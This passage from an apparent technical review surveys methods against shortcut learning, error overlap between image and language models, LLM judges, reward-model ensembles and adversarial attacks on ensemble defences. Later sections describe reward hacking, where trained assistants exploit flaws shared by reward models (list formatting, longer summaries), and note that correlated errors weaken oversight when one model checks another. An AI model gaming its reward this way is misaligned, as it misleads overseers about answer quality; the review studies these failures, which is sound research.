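Average accuracy fell by between 0.7 and 4.9 points, which is the price of giving up a cue that usually works.

A new last layer can only reweight features that the network already computes, so the network must already have learned the core features. Kirichenko and colleagues also checked this directly, using a network trained on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but it scored 94% on the same kinds of bird against plain grey, almost as high as a network trained on birds on grey (95.5%). Its output for a whole picture was also close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. In effect, the network already contained a bird predictor and a background predictor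 and added their scores, and the repair changed the weight given to each.

These networks started from ImageNet pretraining, however, so they may have had good features for birds before they saw any Waterbirds pictures.

### When the core feature is missing

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on the pictures of a digit above a car or truck. A new last layer could tell cars from trucks well if the digit had matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, but not reliably if it had always matched.

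Yang and colleagues draw a less favourable conclusion from the 99% case, where the repaired network reached 81% and a network trained without the shortcut reached 90%. When a coat or dress replaced the car or truck, the figures were 94% and 97%. They take the gap as evidence that the first network never learned some of the features. That is plausible, but they fitted the new layer on a separate validation set, and a shortage of examples there could explain part of the gap.

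A later experiment shows a much larger gap. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained a network from scratch to distinguish cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. The network scored 99.2% on ordinary test pictures and 0% on the worst group. Alavi then made edited copies of the pictures in which the shortcuts were random. Retraining only the last layer on these copies raised worst-group accuracy to 19.0%, and retraining the whole network raised it to 71.3%. For an ImageNet-pretrained network and bird photographs with two shortcuts, the corresponding figures were 95.7% and 98.2%. The tasks also differed in difficulty, but the contrast suggests that the success of last-layer repair depends heavily on what the network learned beforehand.

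Pretraining doesn't always teach a network the features that a new last layer would need to avoid a shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new last layer for an ImageNet network on pictures with altered textures. On pictures where shape and texture conflict, the share of the network's answers that followed shape rose from 21% to 34%. Training the whole network on the altered pictures gave 81%.

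### Training against a shortcut predictor

In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first train a deliberately biased model to rely on the known shortcut, then freeze its weights. They train the main network on the combined output of the two models, and afterwards use the main network alone.

The earlier collection of 1,000 photographs shows why this can work. A partner that uses only the ground is right 95% of the time, so its log-odds b are 2.94 in favour of whichever animal usually stands there. If f is the main network's output, training minimises

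log(1 + e^(−y(f + b))).

At the start f is zero, so each of the 950 ordinary photographs supplies a signal of 0.05 and each of the 50 exceptions supplies 0.95. The ordinary photographs push the main network towards using the ground with a total of 950 × 0.05 = 47.5, but the exceptions push it away by the same amount, 50 × 0.95 = 47.5, so the network gains nothing from the ground. The outline is right in 90% of both sets and wrong in 10%, so the net push towards using it is (0.9 − 0.1) × (47.5 + 47.5) = 76.

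During training, this method is an ensemble that adds its members' log-odds. The developer then drops the member known to be unreliable, so a confident prediction based on the ground can't override the evidence from a cow's outline in a beach photograph. But someone has to know the shortcut well enough to build a predictor that uses little else. The method also needs training photographs where the shortcut fails. If every cow stood on grass, the ground predictor could become almost certain about every photograph, leaving the main network almost no signal for learning any feature.

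The method can do poorly when the shortcut is hard to isolate. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) lists a version of it at 64.1% on nine broad ImageNet categories, where texture is the suspected shortcut, compared with 90.8% for an ordinary network.

### Making the easy feature harder to learn

In their own method, Tiwari and Shenoy attach a small auxiliary network to an early or middle layer of the main network, so they don't need to prepare a partner in advance. While the main network trains on the labels, they alternate between two further steps.

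1. The auxiliary network learns to predict the label from that layer, without changing the main network.
2. They fix the auxiliary network and adjust the layers below it until its prediction is no better than a guess.

With two labels, the second step minimises −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p), where p is the auxiliary network's probability for "cow". This loss is 2.31 when p is 0.99 and falls to its minimum, 0.69, when p is 0.5. The second step therefore erases from the early layers the features simple enough for the auxiliary network to use, so the main network has to learn others.

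The sieve worked very well against colour. On digits whose colour and shape both predicted the label in training, accuracy with random colours rose from 57.0% to 99.5%. On the pictures of cars and trucks, accuracy with random digits rose only from 58.1% to 62.4%. In both cases, the researchers chose the settings using a validation set in which the easy feature was random.

The photographs of activities in unfamiliar places allow a rough comparison with an ensemble. The sieve scored 65.8% when its settings were chosen without shifted pictures, and Tiwari and Shenoy list the gradient-penalty ensemble from 2021 at 64.4%. The 64.4% matches the average score of the ensemble's 64 networks, whose combined outputs scored 66.1%. The sieve's score varied by 1.8 points between runs, so the two methods were about level. However, ordinary networks scored only 35.3% in the sieve experiment, compared with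 62.0% in the ensemble experiment, which used a larger pretrained network. Tiwari and Shenoy suggest that isolating feature classes in fairly independent predictors, then combining the predictors, might extract more than their method does.

A simpler approach is to change the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam, which is already standard in many applications, also divides by the recent size of that parameter's gradients, which speeds up the learning of weak features relative to strong ones. In its simplest form, Adam uses only the gradient's sign. In the earlier two-weight model, the weights for ground and outline would then grow equally instead of in the ratio 3 to 1. At a training margin of 5, both would be 1.25, and the output for a cow on sand would be −3.75 + 1.25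 = −2.5. This is better than the −4 from ordinary gradient descent, but the model would still classify the cow as a camel.

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, prove a related result for small nonlinear networks. On data with two useful features, gradient descent learns a straight boundary that uses one of them, while the sign-based rule learns a bent boundary that uses both. They also report that Adam did better than SGD on six datasets with shortcuts, but they do not recommend it for every task. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports a case where learning features more evenly hurt. It tested Muon, an optimiser that learns features still more evenly than Adam, on pictures of digits with a misleading pixel added. Muon did better than SGD when the pixel was bright, but SGD did better when it was faint, because SGD's preference for the dominant feature then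 favoured the digit.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learn the activation function, the nonlinear curve that each unit applies to its input. They define the curve by about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a fresh network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusts the curve to improve that network's validation results. On ordinary image classification, the learned curves were hardly better than the standard ones. In cases of shortcut learning, different curves led networks to use different image features. This could be a way to make specialised predictors, but it still requires validation data that indicate which feature is wanted.

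### Silencing the units that carry the shortcut

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, try to reduce a trained network's reliance on a shortcut without changing its weights. A single unit often responds to both the shortcut and the core feature, so switching it off would damage both. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activity of the second-to-last layer as a longer list of units, few of which are active at once. Using a few images labelled by whether they contain the shortcut, they find the 1% of these units whose activity correlates most with it. They set those units to zero, convert the list back, and pass the result to the original last layer.

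The table gives worst-group accuracy. The skin pictures show tumours, and coloured bandages appear mostly with benign ones.

| Network and task | Labels per group | Unrepaired | New last layer | Silenced units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, skin tumours | 25 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% |
| ResNet-50, skin tumours | 200 | 33.5% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 25 | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.3% |
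| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 25 | 20.2% | 58.4% | 41.2% |

With very few labels, silencing units did far better than a new last layer on the skin pictures and somewhat better on Waterbirds with the same network. With the older AlexNet, it did much worse on Waterbirds. The method depends on the autoencoder finding units that separate bandages from tumours, or backgrounds from birds, which it does not always do.

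### Removing one shortcut can expose another

Most of these tests contain one known shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. It contains images of city cars and country cars. In the training images, the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time. The table shows how many points of accuracy each method loses when one or both cues don't match the car.

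| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Worst-group training, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Worst-group training, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| One output layer per shortcut | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Correcting for one shortcut more than doubled the damage from the other.

Alavi explains part of this with a model that adds the log-odds of independent cues. Suppose the outline is right 90% of the time, the ground 95% and the colour of the light 80%. Their weights are then 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39. The table shows the totals for a cow with a clear outline on sand.

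| Light | All three cues | Without the light |
|---|---|---|
| Usual for cows | 2.20 − 2.94 + 1.39 = 0.65, "cow" | −0.74, "camel" |
| Usual for camels | 2.20 − 2.94 − 1.39 = −2.13, "camel" | −0.74, "camel" |

Removing the light improves the worst case but makes the classifier wrong in the other case, where the light had been cancelling the ground's error. Removing the ground instead leaves the outline's 2.20 against the light's 1.39, so the classifier follows the outline in either light. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy for particular groups. On the bird photographs, where the shortcuts were the background and a watermark, removing the background cue cut accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5% but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Removing both shortcuts raised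 worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

Using separate predictors avoids only part of this problem. If a developer removes the ground predictor from an ensemble, the others do not change, whereas a single network may rely more on the light after retraining. But an ensemble that adds log-odds uses the same arithmetic as the table, so removing the light predictor would have the same effect on the cow.

Li and colleagues' remedy, in the last row of the UrbanCars table, is a partial version of the proposal. They train several output layers on one shared network, each on pictures with one kind of edit, such as a swapped background. A gate learns to recognise the kind of edit and weights the layers accordingly. They tested on ImageNet whether the separate layers were necessary. Adding a watermark to every test picture lowered accuracy by 6.2 points for the full method, 6.7 for a single layer trained on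 all the edits, and 17.8 for a plain average of the separate layers. The full method also lost the least accuracy on misleading backgrounds and on one of two texture tests, but both alternatives did better on the other texture test. Separate layers therefore helped on most of the tests when the gate combined them, but on watermarks, averaging them lowered accuracy far more than using a single layer did.

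### Comparing the methods on equal terms

The methods have different costs and need different information.

| Method | Networks in use | Training | Labels that expose the shortcut | Knowledge of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K separate predictors | K | K runs | None to train, some to choose or weight predictors | Feature classes, unless training drives the predictors apart |
| New last layer | 1 | One run and a short linear fit | A small set with balanced groups | Enough to define the groups |
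| Biased partner | 1 | Two runs | Exceptions in the training data | Enough to build the partner |
| Feature sieve | 1 | One longer run, repeated to find settings | Optional, for choosing settings | None |
| Different optimiser | 1 | One run | None | None |
| Learned activation function | 1 | Many runs | A validation set that favours the core feature | Enough to design that set |
| Silenced units | 1, plus an autoencoder | One run and a short fit | 50 or more marked pictures | Enough to mark it |

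Few studies compare methods on equal terms. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) finds that researchers seldom compare similar methods, partly because they use different terms and make different assumptions about the available data. Even the same method can get very different scores. On UrbanCars pictures where both cues mislead, last-layer retraining reached about 45% in Li and colleagues' experiments, while Alavi reports a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%. They may have used different data to retrain the layer.

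*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several repairs under the same conditions. In one task, networks were trained to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. In another, they were trained to detect deposits in retinal scans, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut. The test reversed both links. Scores are the percentage chance that a network ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, so guessing would score 50.

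| Method | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans | Training time, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 46 | 74 | 6 minutes |
| Rebalancing | 84 | 90 | 2 minutes |
| Adversarial training | 64 | 93 | 19 minutes |
| Split representation | 49 | 88 | 14 minutes |
| Split representation and rebalancing | 85 | 98 | 3 minutes |

Rebalancing trains the network on the rare combinations more often. Adversarial training here penalises the network when a second classifier can predict the shortcut from its representation. The split representation reserves one part for the disease and another for the shortcut, and penalises any statistical dependence between them. This is similar to dividing features into classes within one network, but on the X-rays it barely helped without rebalancing.

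Müller and Berens did not test an ensemble, and every repair they tested used a shortcut label for each training image. Where such labels exist, though, separate predictors would have to beat a repair that took two minutes.

None of these experiments compares specialised predictors with last-layer retraining using the same data, pretraining, labels and computation. Jain and colleagues' work on CelebA can't provide this comparison, because their networks classified sex, with hair colour as the shortcut, while Kirichenko and colleagues' networks classified hair colour, with sex as the shortcut.

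### Paying for several networks

Running K networks of the same size takes about K times as much computation as running one, so a fair test would give the single network the same total amount of computation. Abe and colleagues found in 2022 that a single larger network can match an ensemble of smaller ones. In Hidayat's test on digits with misleading backgrounds, one larger network beat two smaller ones with nearly the same total number of parameters. The networks in both studies received the same inputs, so a larger network might still fail to match an ensemble in which one member never receives the background.

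Zhang and Bottou found that separate networks did better than a single network at equal size. Yang and colleagues found the same at roughly equal pretraining compute. However, both comparisons tested transfer to new tasks rather than reliance on a shortcut.

Distillation could remove the extra computation needed to run an ensemble. A developer trains a single "student" network to reproduce the outputs of the finished ensemble, then discards the ensemble. Müller and Berens describe medical versions in which the teacher trains on curated or balanced data. When the teachers are specialised predictors, the choice of pictures is critical. If the student sees only cows on grass and camels on sand, the outline and ground predictors agree on nearly all of them, and the student can imitate both by learning the ground. It needs pictures on which the teachers disagree and their combined answer is right.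 Jain and colleagues' results illustrate the need for disagreement. Their final networks, which learned from the labels of a shape predictor and a texture predictor, did much better on CelebA when the unlabelled pool was balanced than when it was skewed.

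## Do separately trained models fail on different inputs?

Running several networks is worth the extra computation only if they fail on different inputs. Most of the predictors described so far came from a single research group, which could choose how they differed. Large models built by different teams have different training data, architectures and objectives, which might lead them to make different errors. This is largely true of image models, but language models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

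### Correcting overlap for accuracy

Two accurate models are usually both right, so counting how often they are right or wrong together overstates what they share. Let a₁ and a₂ be the models' accuracies. If their errors were unrelated, the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong would be

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

If the observed share is c_obs, the error overlap is

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

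Error consistency is 0 for models whose errors are unrelated and 1 for models that are wrong on exactly the same inputs. Geirhos and others introduced it in 2020 to compare image networks with people.

The table shows two pairs of models, each tested on 1,000 photographs.

| | Both models 90% accurate | Both models 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 840 | 540 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 340 |
| Exactly one right | 120 | 120 |
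| c_obs | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| c_exp | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| k | 0.33 | 0.75 |

In each pair, the two models are both right or both wrong on 88% of the photographs, but the errors of the less accurate pair overlap far more. For equally accurate models, k equals the ordinary correlation between their errors. That correlation was about 0.2 for Jain and colleagues' most different shape and texture predictors.

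### Image models trained in different ways

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image models. They paired a standard ResNet-50 with models that differed from it increasingly, first in random seed, then in training settings, architecture, training objective and finally training data. The main comparison included only models with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, so a pair could not do better just because one member was much stronger.

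The more the training methods differed, the larger the share of pictures that exactly one model classified correctly. The merged prediction also got a larger fraction of those pictures right, because each model was more confident on the kinds of pictures it classified well. For example, CLIP did better on man-made objects and ResNet-50 on nature.

Of the models paired with ResNet-50, ALIGN was the most different. It learned from captioned pictures and classified ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet's labels. ResNet-50 alone scored 76.5%, ALIGN alone scored 75.5%, and the two together scored 83.4%. Adding a clearly weaker model could also help, though the gain varied a lot.

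| Stronger model | Weaker model | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 76.2% | Small CLIP, 63.3% | 77.7% |
| EfficientNet-B3, 80.9% | ALIGN, 75.5% | 84.9% |
| BiT, 82.9% | ALIGN, 75.5% | 83.2% |
| Large CLIP, 85.1% | SEResNeXt, 77.6% | 85.7% |

The models had also learned different features. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues joined the representations of two models, kept the least redundant features, and counted how many a linear classifier needed to reach 76% accuracy. The classifier needed 2,304 features when the models differed only in random seed and 512 when they were trained on different data.

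These are some of the best results for combining independently built models, but they come from ordinary ImageNet images, which would not reveal whether the models share a reliance on the background. CLIP and ALIGN were also trained on far more images than ResNet-50, so part of the gain probably came from the extra data.

### Language models from different companies

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. The Hugging Face leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The Helm leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often both chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly.

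| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong option, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models chose among wrong options at random | 13% | 33% |

Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but on HELM accuracy mattered more. In a regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies were estimated to agree on 60% of the questions both got wrong. Coming from the same company added 2 percentage points, while raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added 13.5. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

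Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined the formula for k. The original counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. Their version, CAPA, counts only identical answers and uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options. For m options, the agreement expected by chance becomes

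p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. With ten options and p₁ = p₂ = 0.5, this is 0.28 instead of 0.5.

One study sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

This overlap affects systems in which one language model checks another. Nine models grading the answers of others gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Overlap also affects training. A stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. Jain and colleagues' co-training relied on the same kind of difference.

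### Hard questions or shared flaws?

Some of this overlap would occur even if the models had nothing in common, partly because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one option attracts 70% of wrong answers and two others attract 15% each, two unrelated models that are both wrong will choose the same option 53.5% of the time, which is not far below the 60% on Helm.

Questions also differ in difficulty, which can make k positive even when the models' errors are unrelated among questions of equal difficulty. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each answer 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones correctly. Each model's overall accuracy is 70%, and if their errors are unrelated within each half, k is 0.30.

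Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with this in mind. One of them had also worked on the 2025 study of the leaderboards. They modelled the probability that model j handles answer option i correctly as

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the option is to judge, aᵢ is how much ability matters for it, and Φ converts the total into a probability. They then measured how far the models' errors still moved together after subtracting these predictions. The remaining correlations were much smaller than in the earlier studies, and some were slightly negative.

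However, this correction can also hide real overlap. If every model in a collection fails a question because of the same flaw, the method classifies the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, almost no correlation remained, but it reappeared once they added models from other companies. They also proved that a flexible enough account of the questions and models can explain away any pattern of agreement. They concluded that some real overlap existed on Hugging Face, because models clustered by developer and family and not by subject, but they could not tell whether it existed on Helm.

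The cause of the overlap doesn't affect the result of a vote, but it matters to a developer who wants to reduce the overlap. Training another predictor on different features could correct a shared shortcut, but it could not supply information missing from the question.

Two later studies used stricter baselines and still found excess overlap in failures. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from six families. For each pair, it estimated a question's difficulty from the other 16 models and gave extra weight to joint failures on easy questions. Many pairs still failed together more often than expected, including pairs among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

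Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict how much two models' errors overlap without a labelled test. They collected open-ended answers from 38 models and compressed them in pairs, because compressing two texts together saves more space when they contain similar patterns. On ten separate benchmarks, they measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer beyond chance, with 1 as the maximum. The average was 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar texts and 0.09 for those with the least similar. Comparing texts this way could help a developer choose models to combine, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

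### What another vote is worth

If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, the average of their errors is as noisy as that of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 no number of models can be worth more than two independent ones.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the formula to language models that judge which of two answers is better. The table gives results for 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for such judges. The six leading models are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three versions of Gemini.

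| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | n_eff | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

If three judges were each 92% accurate and made errors independently, their majority vote would be about 98% accurate. The majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was 93.3% accurate, barely above their average individual accuracy. On 300 pairs from a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the three models averaged 71% and their majority vote scored 68%.

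The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, so adding the small models doubled n_eff, which measures how varied the errors are. On RewardBench, however, this raised the accuracy of the six leading models' vote by only 1.5 points, and the vote of the best three models was still more accurate. A high n_eff therefore does not guarantee an accurate vote, although on the safety data the vote of all eleven models was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

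Two other papers also report high overlap between models' errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. Thirty such models were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Other research typically finds 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes almost everyone wrong in the same direction.

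*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that at least one answered correctly on 98.4% of the legal questions. Their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Choosing a correct model whenever there was one would have gained almost eight points over the best single model, but the votes alone did not show which model was right.

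Company and model family are poor guides to which models will fail on different inputs. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found more error overlap between a Gemma model and a large Qwen model than between two Qwen models of different sizes. The paper also tested replacing one judge's verdicts with those of other groups of models. The gain was 10 points for the group whose errors overlapped least with the judge's (k = 0.34) and 3 points for the group whose errors overlapped most (k = 0.65). The comparison covered only six groups, so the link between lower overlap and larger gains is suggestive at best.

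*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a contrary result. The errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, compared with 0.90 for those of the weaker models. This result covers only one pair of models and a small set of tasks, but it suggests that leading models do not share their errors on every kind of task.

Accounting for overlap between models does not always improve a vote much. Kuai and colleagues combined three judges on 500 questions. A plain majority vote scored 84.7%, weighting the judges by accuracy raised this to 88.1%, and also accounting for their overlap raised it only to 88.2%.

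None of these language models was restricted to a particular class of features, so their overlapping failures do not show that restricted predictors would fail together. But the overlap does mean that using models from several companies is not a substitute for restricting the features. Training language models to differ may also be hard, since Yunis's penalties did not clearly work better than different random seeds.

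### Reward models with the same flaws

Shared errors do more damage when another system learns to exploit them. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which scores each answer. The reward model learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers, and it estimates the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores. If the reward model gives some bad answers high scores, the language model can learn to produce them, which researchers call reward hacking.

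Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles of reward models prevent reward hacking. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 answers, their top choices differed more than half the time.

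The formula above depends only on the difference between two scores, so one reward model might give a pair of answers 1 and 0 while another gives them 11 and 10. Taking the median or minimum across models would then be meaningless, so the researchers added a penalty that keeps each model's scores near zero. Averaging the scores usually worked about as well as more cautious rules, such as subtracting the standard deviation from the average.

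In one test, reward models chose the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared the choice with an ordinary summary. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that were pretrained separately. The separately pretrained models differed both in their seeds and in the sample of text they saw during pretraining.

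The ensembles still had flaws that every member shared. After training against an ensemble, an assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward models scored factual accuracy instead, the summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

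Summary length is an example of a shortcut. People slightly preferred longer summaries, so length helped predict their choices. But it stopped being a reliable sign of quality once a language model could raise its score by writing more.

Coste and others (2023) had earlier been more optimistic about such ensembles, but they used artificial preference labels and did not vary the pretraining. Much of the later work has tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions whose members share one network but have separate final layers, and others that average the parameters of several reward models. Members that share most of a network probably share more of its flaws, so these versions don't test whether greater diversity would remove shared flaws. A closer test of the original proposal would include a reward model that receives the answers with their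 list formatting removed, so that it could not reward lists.

### When someone searches for a shared weakness

Deliberate attacks are the strictest test of whether models fail on different inputs. An attacker can make a network misclassify a photograph by changing every pixel by an amount too small for people to notice. The altered photograph often fools other networks too, including ones the attacker has never examined.

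Networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn many of the same faint but predictive patterns, so they often respond similarly to small changes in a picture. For example, suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, with each weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the output reduces it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, which can turn a confident "cow" into "camel". If a second network has weights of the same size, and their signs match the first network's on 80% of the pixels, the same altered picture lowers its output by (0.8 − 0.2) × 2 = 1.2.

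If the signs matched on only half of the pixels, the altered picture would have no net effect on the second network's output. But an attacker who knew both networks could change only the pixels where the signs match, which would lower both outputs by 1. With eight networks whose signs are unrelated, an attacker could still lower the average output by about 0.55. So diversity weakens an attack on the whole ensemble but doesn't stop it.

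DVERGE, a method published by Huanrui Yang and others in 2020, is meant to give each network in an ensemble different weaknesses. It makes tiny changes to a picture of, say, a cow until one network's internal features for it resemble those for a picture of a camel. People still see a cow, but the picture now contains the fragile features that this network associates with camels. The other networks are then trained to label the picture "cow", so they learn not to depend on those features. This is similar to disagreement training, but for patterns too faint to see. DVERGE mainly defends against pictures altered to fool a different network, because an attacker with access to the whole ensemble can still search for a change that misleads most of its members.

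"Ensemble everything everywhere" (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes a defence that combines predictions from several layers of one network. The network receives noisy copies of the picture at several resolutions, and a classifier attached to each layer scores the possible labels. A rule called CrossMax then rescales the scores so that no layer or label can dominate, and ranks each label by its third-highest score across the layers.

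Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested the defense independently in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The table shows the share of 100 test images that the defended network classified correctly when attackers could change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard collection of attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
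| Longer search for harmful changes | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same search, on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Strongest combination of attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The defence had mostly made harmful changes to an image harder to find. Its random noise and CrossMax made the loss so uneven that following the gradient failed to find them. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, found harmful changes for that version, and used the same altered images against the real defence. They also averaged the gradient over many random copies of the input. The first version of their evaluation had a bug that allowed changes ten times too large, and these figures come from the corrected version.

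This is only indirect evidence about separately trained predictors, because all the layers belonged to one network and depended on the same early features. But *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) reports that an earlier defence, which combined predictions from differently transformed pictures, also failed to provide the expected protection once the researchers adapted their attacks to it.

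Zhang and colleagues list three approaches that have proved more reliable: training on adversarial images, proving that small changes to an image cannot alter the answer, and randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing also combines many predictions, often a thousand, but they all come from one network classifying noisy copies of the same image.
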